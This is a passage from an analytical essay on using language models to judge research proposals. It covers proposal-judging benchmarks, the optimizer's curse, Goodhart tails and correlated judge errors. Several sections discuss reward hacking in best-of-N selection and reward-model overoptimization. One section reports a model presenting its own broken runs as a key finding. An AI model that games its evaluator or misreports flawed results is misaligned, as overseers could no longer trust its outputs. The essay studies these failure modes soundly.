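Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested language models against an outside standard. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers had given similar scores for soundness, meaning how well the methods support the conclusions. They dropped the papers with middling scores and used a model to extract each remaining paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without its results. This gave them 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 weak according to the reviewers.

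Ho and colleagues then asked twelve models to classify the proposals. They used one prompt for an ordinary assessment and a stricter one in which they told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column below combines the average approval rates with the numbers of sound and weak proposals.

| | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Sound share of approved proposals |
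|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 63% |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 72% |

With the ordinary prompt, the average model was barely better than no filter. The strict prompt removed most of the weak proposals, but also nearly two thirds of the sound ones. Its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, approving 28% of the weak proposals instead of 72%, while still approving 66% of the sound ones.

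The reviewers who supplied the labels had seen the full papers, so they may have noticed weaknesses that were not visible in the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels contain errors too.

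This bias matters more for a filter that passes or fails each proposal than for a ranking. Judges can agree and still be wrong. *APRES* (2026) reports that model reviewers agree with one another about acceptance more often than the NeurIPS committees did. This suggests the model reviewers make few random errors, but two judges that approve almost everything would also agree most of the time.

### TASTE and the judgment of safety proposals

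In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research. They started with 93 human-written proposals for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, and the researchers added some of their own, for a final set of 45 questions.

The same model then wrote 80 proposals per question. A model judge cut each set to 20, and an AI agent with some human guidance chose three of those, favoring ones that resembled the human-written proposals. This selection took place before any expert scored the proposals, and it probably left the remaining 135 closer together in quality, which would make them harder to rank.

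Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. Four of them rated the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They had about six minutes per proposal, while reviewers in the Stanford study took 32. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

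To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. This tests whether discussion made researchers agree more with colleagues they hadn't talked to. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
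|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Over all judgments together, agreement was no higher after discussion than before. Among strong-confidence judgments it rose by nine percentage points, but this is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, so the difference could be due to chance.

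The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or someone didn't know about earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these. Another 23% came from different predictions, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Carrying out the research might settle these. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, so neither was necessarily wrong. The rest had other causes.

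### What the filtering does

To test models on comparisons with clear answers, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also included pairs written for different questions.

This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs, which covered 50 of the 135 proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers.

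They estimated expert accuracy on this set at 77% by checking how often the "correct" proposal in a pair had the higher score. Often only the person who set the answer had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each one from researchers who hadn't discussed it with that person. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Without the four most repeated proposals, it was about 70%.

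Filtering for pairs with large score gaps raises agreement even if it doesn't make the researchers more accurate, because those pairs are easier on average. If errors were normally distributed and each person's scores had a reliability of 0.3, two people would agree on about 60% of all pairs. A two-point gap in TASTE is about 2.1 standard deviations of the researchers' scores, and the two would agree on about 68% of pairs that one of them scored that far apart.

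Baig and colleagues also used the same agreement data to check that the filters worked, which may have slightly inflated the 77%. A laboratory ranking a whole pool of proposals would have to judge the close calls that TASTE leaves out, so the unfiltered agreement of 53% is more informative for it.

The models did worse than the experts on the filtered pairs. Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of about five points, which is almost exactly the spread that guessing on 92 pairs would produce. If all nineteen had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Choosing the top model from this leaderboard is therefore also subject to the optimizer's curse.

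Some better evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason more. When it could see the questions that the proposals were written for, its accuracy was 69% on pairs written for different questions, but only 31% on pairs written for the same question. The models seemed to favor proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions said not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

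TASTE also gives the humans an advantage. The experts talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone, and the test used pairs on which an expert had a strong opinion. Before discussion, the experts' preferences were also close to chance.

A model that disagrees with experts isn't always wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored models on measured results instead of expert opinion. The models chose a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems, and a separate AI system ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. But it could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, which isn't possible when ranking proposals that nobody has carried out.

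### Agreement in other pools

Other studies of AI-generated proposals found more agreement. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. Proposals from nine systems probably vary more in quality than the preselected ones in TASTE, which would raise the correlation even if the experts were no better at judging them.

The three best model judges in that study had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, which *IdeaScientist* treats as comparable to the agreement between the experts. That comparison slightly favors the models because an average of two scores contains less error than either one. A third expert of the same quality should have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average.

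In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), agreement among people choosing the better of two proposals was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between novelty ratings from a panel of models and those from experts on 98 proposals. This was close to its estimate for human reviewers, but the uncertainty was large enough that the panel's correlation could be substantially higher or lower than theirs.

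### From agreement to expected disappointment

TASTE reports how often researchers agreed on pairs, but the formula for the overstatement uses a reliability. Converting agreement to reliability requires assuming that true values and errors are normally distributed and that different raters' errors are independent.

Take two random proposals. The gap between one rater's scores is the true gap plus the difference between two errors. The true gap has a variance of 2s², and the difference between the errors has a variance of 2e². A second rater sees the same true gap with different errors, so the correlation between the two raters' gaps is 2s²/(2s² + 2e²), which is r. The raters agree when their gaps have the same sign. For two normal quantities with an average of zero and a correlation of r, the probability of this is:

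1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If this is 0.53, a single rater's reliability is about 0.09, and the rater's errors are spread about three times as widely as true quality. If that rater scored 100 proposals, the top score would be about 8 standard deviations of true quality above the average, but the winning proposal would be only about 0.8 standard deviations better than average.

In TASTE, the researchers' scores averaged about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With a reliability of 0.09, the highest-scoring of 100 proposals would get about 4.9 but deserve about 2.8. On the researchers' scale, 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced, full-time alignment researcher, and 3 meant one that a trainee in a research program might have.

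The next table repeats the calculation for several groups of raters. Each lead is in units of the spread of true quality within that group's own pool, so the rows show how much of a lead is real but not which pool has the best winner.

| One rater's scores | Reliability | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, all judgments before discussion | 0.09 | 8.2s | 0.8s |
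| Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR 2027 first round | 0.19 | 5.8s | 1.1s |
| Huang, NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers | 0.26 | 4.9s | 1.3s |
| Baig and colleagues, strong confidence after discussion | 0.54 | 3.4s | 1.8s |
| *IdeaScientist*, two experts | 0.56 | 3.4s | 1.9s |

Even in the first row, the researchers could have been doing better than chance. Two raters with a reliability of 0.09 agree only 53% of the time because both make errors, but under the same assumptions each would pick the truly better proposal about 60% of the time.

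The figures for TASTE are only illustrative. The 53% is based on 328 comparisons, and even if these were all independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 58%. That corresponds to a reliability between zero and about 0.26. The 49% agreement after discussion would give a negative reliability, which is impossible for a share of variance.

The scores were also coarser than the formula assumes. Nearly three quarters of them were a 2 or a 3, and researchers were told to expect many near-ties. The 53% figure excludes ties, so it probably overstates how well the researchers could rank a whole pool. If the researchers made some of the same errors, the formula would treat those as true quality and overstate the reliability further.

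Differences in priorities have the opposite effect, because the formula counts every disagreement as error. A laboratory with clear priorities and a judge that shared them could expect higher reliability than the 53% implies.

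## How the number of candidates changes the bias

The last table gave the winner's lead in pools of 100 proposals. A language model can write thousands, and each one added to the pool raises the chance of both a good proposal and a lucky score.

### Growth of the expected maximum

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the size of the pool affects the winner only through k, the expected maximum. The next table applies this to the running example, where true values and errors each have a standard deviation of one point.

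| Proposals (N) | Expected maximum (k) | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The largest pool is a thousand times the size of the smallest, but its winner is only two and a half times as far ahead. The first tenfold increase in pool size adds about 0.7 points of true value, the second about 0.5, and the third about 0.4.

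The bias grows slowly as the number of candidates increases because, in a normal distribution, each additional standard deviation is rarer by a larger factor. About one draw in 160 exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, one in 4,300 exceeds 3.5, and one in 294,000 exceeds 4.5. Going from 2.5 to 3.5 therefore takes about 27 times as many draws, and going from 3.5 to 4.5 takes about 68 times as many.

Writers often approximate k by √(2 ln N), which is too high for pools of these sizes. The largest of N draws should lie near the level that one draw in N exceeds. The approximation uses e^(−x²/2) as the chance of exceeding x, but the real chance is smaller by a factor of roughly x√(2π). For 100 proposals it gives 3.03, which is 21% too high and which only about one draw in 830 exceeds. For 10,000 it is still 11% too high. Hu and Tang note that for the four rewrites per round in their experiments, it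 gives 1.67 when the correct value is 1.03. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a version that subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln N)). This gives slightly low values, 2.37 for 100 proposals and 3.74 for 10,000.

The winner's true lead and the overstatement are both proportional to k, so half of its apparent lead is real in every row of the table. Because the true lead grows with the pool, a larger pool still gives a better proposal on average.

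At the Stanford study's 32 minutes per review, scoring 900 more proposals would take 480 hours and raise the winner's true value by half a point. Keeping the original 100 proposals and halving the spread of the judge's errors would help nearly as much, raising the winner's true lead from 1.77 to 2.24.

A large pool is also a poor substitute for a good judge. The winner's true lead is k√r standard deviations of true quality, where r is the judge's reliability. With the reliability of 0.09 estimated from the TASTE researchers' first scores, the best-scored of 10,000 proposals would have a true lead of 1.16, only slightly more than the 1.09 that a judge with a reliability of 0.5 would get from a pool of ten.

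### Pools of similar proposals

These figures assume that each proposal is an independent draw, but language models often repeat ideas. Of the 4,000 seed ideas that Si and colleagues generated per topic, only about 200 were distinct. The expected maximum is 3.62 for 4,000 independent ideas and 2.75 for 200. The share of new ideas in each batch fell as generation continued, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off, so another 4,000 would have added few.

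An exact copy that receives the same score as the original adds nothing to the bias. Copies do harm if the judge scores each one separately with a fresh error, because they give the idea more chances of a lucky score. If two ideas are equally good but one appears once and the other 100 times, the highest error averages zero for the first and 2.51 standard deviations for the second. A pipeline that ranked proposals without removing duplicates would therefore favor the ideas its generator repeats most.

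Proposals can also resemble each other without being copies. Suppose the scores of any two candidates in the pool have a correlation of c. Each score then consists of a part common to the whole pool, with a share c of the variance, and an individual part with the remaining 1 − c. The common part averages zero over many pools, and it shifts all the scores in a pool equally, so only the individual parts affect the ranking. Their standard deviation is √(1 − c) times that of the full scores, so the winner's expected lead shrinks by the same factor.

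The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the same lead. If c is 0.5, a pool of 200 proposals has an effective number of about 24, and a pool of 10,000 has an effective number of about 190.

The overstatement can grow even when the winner's lead in score shrinks. In the running example with 100 proposals, suppose that half of the variance in true quality is common to the pool, perhaps because all the proposals are variations on one idea, while the errors remain independent. The correlation between scores is then 0.25, and the winner's lead in score falls from 3.55 to 3.07. Its true lead falls by more, from 1.77 to 1.02, so the overstatement rises to 2.05. This happens because the proposals differ less in quality, so errors affect the ranking more.

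Errors that the whole pool shares don't affect the choice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, these errors made up 40% to 56% of the error variance, because all the rewrites in a round shared the same questions and current instructions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with the same phrases. Adding a second generator may therefore increase the effective number of candidates by less than the number of proposals it adds. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of output diversity, reports that the variety each new essay adds to a collection declines faster for model-written essays than for human ones. Prompting helps only partly, since some prompts in *IDEAFix* (2026) made individual ideas more novel but left the models' solutions as a whole similar in meaning.

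Researchers have not settled how strong this pattern is, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence for it. A ranking also depends on scores, and proposals that are similar in meaning may not have similar scores. Two proposals on the same subject may differ greatly in value if only one has a workable experiment. Estimating c for research proposals would require scoring many pools and comparing the variation within each pool with the variation between them.

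### How rare mistakes take over a large pool

If errors were normally distributed, an error of five standard deviations would occur about once in 3.5 million scores. Real judges may make large mistakes much more often, for instance by missing a flaw that makes a whole project pointless.

Suppose the judge in the running example scores 999 out of 1,000 proposals as before, with an error spread of one point. For the remaining proposal, the error spread is 20 points, and the scale has no ceiling. These errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so the judge is still unbiased.

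| Proposals (N) | Chance that a badly misjudged proposal wins | Winner's true lead | True lead if all errors had a spread of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4% | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 34% | 1.54 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.13 | 2.72 |

In a pool of 100, the rare mistakes hardly matter. In a pool of 10,000, about ten proposals are badly misjudged, and one of them almost always outscores every correctly judged proposal. The winner is then barely better than a random pick, although it scores about 30 points above average.

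Ordinary measures of a judge's quality would not reveal the problem. About 99.8% of pairs contain no badly misjudged proposal, so this judge would score almost as well as the original on a test of pairwise accuracy. Its error variance is only 1.4, compared with 1 for the original. A judge with normal errors of that variance would pick a winner with a true lead of 2.49 from the pool of 10,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Call a candidate's true value V and its error X, so that its score is V + X. Their Theorem 5 applies to the expected true value of candidates that score at least t, and it has four conditions:

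- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors.
- Large true values are much rarer than large errors, in the sense that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than the pool they came from.

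The subexponential condition is slightly stricter than having a heavy tail. It means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The limit is 2 because either error can be the large one. When an error and a true value add up to a very high score, the error likewise almost always accounts for nearly all of it.

The proof compares how easily candidates of different quality can reach the threshold. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. To score 100 points above average, an average proposal needs an error of at least 100, while one that is truly 2 points better needs an error of at least 98. The better proposal is only 1.06 times as likely to reach the threshold, so passing it is almost no evidence of quality. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of one, the better proposal is about 80 million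 times as likely as the average one to pass a threshold of only 10.

Theorem 6 in the same paper covers light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches 0, as it does for normal errors, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the top-scored candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. An earlier blog post by Kwa and Thomas, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the difference between the two cases. With normal distributions, a very high score most likely combines a moderately large true value with a moderately large error, whereas with heavy tails it most likely combines an ordinary amount of one with an extreme amount of the other.

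The result therefore depends on whether the projects' values or the judge's errors have the heavier tail. If a few research projects are enormously more valuable than the rest, and the judge's errors are never comparably large, then an extreme score is excellent evidence of quality. This follows from the same theorem with V and X exchanged.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when true values lie between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, the correlation between score and true value can become negative among the top-scored candidates. This happens because power-law errors that exceed some level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose the density of the errors falls as 1/x⁵ and only candidates scoring above 10 pass. Those with a true value of 1 need an error of at least 9, and their average score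 is 13.0. Those with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 10, and their average score is higher, at 13.3.

They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be under such errors. If scores and true values have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole pool, choosing a group smaller than the top half may already be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits do not apply to normally distributed errors, under which the correlation among top candidates weakens very slowly and stays positive.

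A negative correlation at the top does not make the winner worse than a random pick. If errors are independent of true value, the expected true value of candidates above any threshold is at least the pool average. Ranking would waste a laboratory's effort but would not lead it to choose unusually bad projects.

### Errors that depend on quality

That reassurance no longer holds if the judge makes larger errors on weak proposals than on strong ones. Suppose half the proposals in a pool are weak, with a true value of 4, and half are strong, with a true value of 6. The judge's errors are normally distributed and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 2 points for weak proposals and 1 point for strong ones. When the judge compares one of each, it scores the strong one higher 81% of the time.

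With ten proposals, the top-scoring strong one gets 7.2 on average and the top-scoring weak one gets 6.3. With 100, the figures are 8.2 and 8.5, and with 1,000 they are 9.0 and 10.1. A laboratory using this judge would usually choose a strong proposal from ten but a weak one from a thousand.

Yano and colleagues describe this as a competition between the tails of two distributions. In their setting, each answer to a problem is either correct or incorrect, and scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct answers have the higher average score, so the top-scoring answer in a small pool tends to be correct. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, the top-scoring answer in a large pool tends to be incorrect. The switch happens at a pool size of roughly exp(Δμ² / (2Δσ²)), where Δμ is the gap between the two groups' averages and Δσ is the gap between their standard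 deviations.

This crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the averages are one point apart, a difference of 0.3 in the standard deviations puts it at about 260 candidates, and a difference of 0.2 puts it at about 268,000. The formula uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is unreliable for small pools. For the weak and strong proposals above, it gives a crossover at seven candidates, but the exact expected maxima cross at about 54. A laboratory would still have to measure the spread of its judge's errors very precisely, separately for good and bad proposals, to know whether a pool of 1,000 was safe.

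More general results show that much depends on how error and quality are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when true value and error are jointly normal and true value has the larger variance, higher scores still bring higher true value, even if the two are correlated. When the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst candidates, selecting on the score drives true value to its minimum. In the paper's example, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer when error and true value are dependent.

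### What happened in best-of-N experiments

Choosing the highest-scoring proposal is the same procedure as best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Answers take much less work to check than research projects, so researchers have been able to test large pools of them.

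Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true values. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them as judges to choose among N candidate answers. As N increased, the true value of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, even as the judges' scores kept rising. Larger judges and judges with more training data gave better results.

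Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the judge. The quantity d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual output, and for best-of-N, d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. They proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For pools of 10 to 10,000, d is always about three quarters of the expected maximum. The formula's first term, αd, therefore grows almost exactly as the normal-error model predicts, while the second term, −βd², lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, so the errors either had some other distribution or depended on the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is more likely, because the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

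Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reproduced the rise and fall with small reward models trained on noisy preferences. In a more controlled test, they made a judge that was exactly right except near the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower true value. When this error affected only the top 5% of answers, it caused losses from about 50 candidates onward. With 50 candidates, the winner comes from the top 5% of the score distribution 92% of the time.

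*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves how the winner's true value changes as N grows, assuming that true value has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's true value keeps rising toward that limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails decay exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the pool average. If errors are instead normal but largest for the worst candidates, best-of-N can end up worse than a random pick.

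Simulations with up to 512 candidates agreed with this. The selected candidate's true value never declined as the pool grew under independent normal errors, but it always eventually declined under the heaviest-tailed errors tested. Some moderately heavy-tailed errors caused no decline up to that size, although the theory predicts one in larger pools. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the judge had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so good average accuracy does not rule out this failure.

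Failures were rarer with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and judge with 32 answers per prompt, and found problems at the top of the ranking only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. No judge caused a decline in accuracy when it was given both the question and the answer. When one judge was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. The decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format had caused it.

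Other studies report failures more often. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N increased, but Gui and colleagues saw no significant decline on the same problems with different judges. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which can cause an incorrect answer to score highest in a large pool. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that actions with overoptimistic scores were chosen more often as the pool grew, though normally distributed errors would also produce that result.

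Best-of-N selection can therefore fail badly. Whether it does depends on the judge's errors at the very top of its ranking, and a test with 32 or 256 candidates is weak evidence of how selection will perform with 10,000.

### Which kind of error research judging has

The evidence on tails comes from reward models, not from judges of research. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a language model and found that the scores were approximately normal. Results for random strings were ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments used artificial heavy tails. Both observations concern scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but don't show whether the errors are larger for bad answers.

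Research scores usually have a maximum, such as 10, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This offers limited protection, because the winner depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing them into a fixed range doesn't change the winner unless it creates ties. If it does, badly misjudged proposals share the top score with good ones, and the laboratory has to choose among them in some other way.

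Judges may occasionally make large errors. Reviewers in the Stanford study complained that some AI-generated proposals used datasets that did not fit the question or relied on unlikely assumptions. One plan required fine-tuning a model with 176 billion parameters, although the generator had instructions to keep projects feasible. A judge that missed such a flaw could give a high score to a project with almost no value. These errors would also depend on a proposal's quality, because only a flawed proposal can benefit from a flaw the judge misses.

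For ambitious proposals, the spread of true value and the spread of error may increase together. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that more complicated plans probably vary more in their effects and are also harder to evaluate. The post leaves open whether the value of alignment research is heavy-tailed. If it is, large pools could be much more useful than the normal model implies, provided the judge's errors have lighter tails.

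The agreement studies described earlier are too small to settle this. If a judge badly misjudges one proposal in 1,000, a sample the size of TASTE's (135) has only a 13% chance of including such a mistake. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 3,000 proposals, and carrying them all out at 100 hours each would take 300,000 hours.

Gui and colleagues recommend a diagnosis that takes less work because it needs only candidates known to be bad. The researcher plots the share of these candidates that score above each value, with the share on a logarithmic scale. If the curve falls ever more steeply, as it does for normal errors, larger pools should keep helping, but if it flattens, the errors have a heavy tail. A laboratory could run this test without carrying out any research by planting fatal flaws in several thousand proposals and having its judge score them. The test would miss flaws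 that nobody thought to plant, and the laboratory would have to repeat it on strong proposals to learn whether the judge's errors depend on quality.

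## Errors shared by the generator and the judge

A judge may overlook the generator's mistakes if both are the same model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran as a test for the research group Epoch AI. The model gave the systems it was evaluating so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the systems' abilities. Epoch's staff recognized a flaw in the setup, but GPT-6 Astra might have missed it as a judge because it had already misread the same evidence.

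Most of the earlier calculations assumed that evaluator errors are independent. Real errors can be correlated in three ways. An error common to the whole pool shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. An error shared by the generator and the judge leads the generator to submit candidates that the judge overrates. Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove an error they all share.

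### Errors common to the whole pool

An equal error on every candidate doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when the laboratory compares the winner with something outside the pool. Suppose all the candidates are model-written, and the judge scores every model-written proposal one point too high. In the running example of 100 proposals that average 5, the winner has an expected true value of 6.77 and now scores 9.55 instead of 8.55. Shrinking that score halfway toward the pool average doesn't remove the extra point, because the average is also a point too high, at 6. The resulting estimate is 7.77, so a laboratory that already had a project worth 7 would drop it for one with an expected value of 6.77.

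The error also affects the ranking if only some candidates receive it. Suppose half of the 100 proposals are human-written and equally good on average, and the judge adds a point only to the model-written ones. A model-written proposal will then win about 86% of the time instead of 50%.

### Selection before the judge sees anything

A generator may write several drafts and submit only the one it rates highest. Suppose it writes M drafts whose true values have standard deviation s. The generator's errors in estimating those values have standard deviation g, the judge's errors have standard deviation e, and the two errors on a given draft have correlation c. The true values and both sets of errors are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of the true values.

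By the generator's own estimate, the draft it submits leads the average draft by k√(s² + g²), where k is now the expected maximum for M draws. The estimate has a covariance of c·g·e with the judge's error, because the generator's error is the only part of the estimate that is related to it. Dividing by the variance of the estimate gives the judge's average error for each point of that lead, c·g·e/(s² + g²). The expected judge's error on the submitted draft is therefore:

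k·c·g·e/√(s² + g²)

If all three standard deviations are one point and M is 100, the judge's average error on the submitted draft is 1.77c points. With a correlation of c = 0.5, that is 0.89 points, before the judge has compared the draft with anything.

| Drafts per submission (M) | True lead of the submitted draft | Judge's error if c = 0.25 | Judge's error if c = 0.5 | Judge's error if c = 1 |
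|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 2.29 |

Private selection by the generator improves the submitted draft, however strongly the generator's errors correlate with the judge's. If the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, the judge will score the draft accurately on average. If the judge repeats the generator's errors exactly, it will overstate the draft's quality by as much as if it had chosen among all the drafts itself.

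When every submission goes through the same private selection, the average error is the same for every submission and doesn't affect the ranking. It matters when some generators discard more drafts than others. Suppose a person submits a first draft with a true value of 7, and a model submits the best of 100 drafts whose true values average 5. The model's draft has an expected true value of 6.77, but with c at 0.5 the judge will give it 7.66 on average, compared with 7 for the person's draft. The judge will favor the worse draft on average whenever c is above about 0.13.

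The judge's selection adds to the error. Suppose it receives 100 submissions, each the best of 100 private drafts. If it repeats the generator's errors exactly, the two steps amount to choosing the top draft from a pool of 10,000. The winner's true lead is then 2.72 points, and its score overstates that lead by 2.72. If the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, the true lead is about 3.0 and the overstatement about 2.0. An independent judge therefore improves the choice a little and makes the winning score considerably more accurate. A laboratory that didn't know about the private drafts would count only 100 candidates and expect an overstatement of 1.77.

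A generator can have the same effect without discarding drafts. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may consider a particular style good and reproduce it. A judge with the same taste would overrate the result, even without knowing its source.

### How much a panel can average away

Averaging several judges' scores removes less error when the judges make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two of n judges have a correlation of c, the variance of their average error is not e²/n but:

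e²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

A panel of n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation c is worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth about 1.6. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c, which here is 1.67.

The next table applies this to the 100 proposals in the running example, where a single judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point.

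| Judges | Effective number | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 1.25 |
| Ten, errors correlated at 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.14 | 0.79 |
| Ten, independent errors | 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

Shared errors also make judges look more reliable than they are. If the two judges' errors correlated at 0.6, their scores in this example would correlate at 0.8, because the scores share both the true values and much of the error. Someone who took that correlation as the reliability would conclude that 80% of the winner's lead on either judge's scores was real, when only half of it was.

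### How similar models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

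On Helm, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to an average of 60% of the questions that both models missed, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

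Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the difference on Helm was only about two percentage points after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, since the regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree about 13 points more than two average models. This suggests that a laboratory can't get independent errors just by choosing strong models from different companies.

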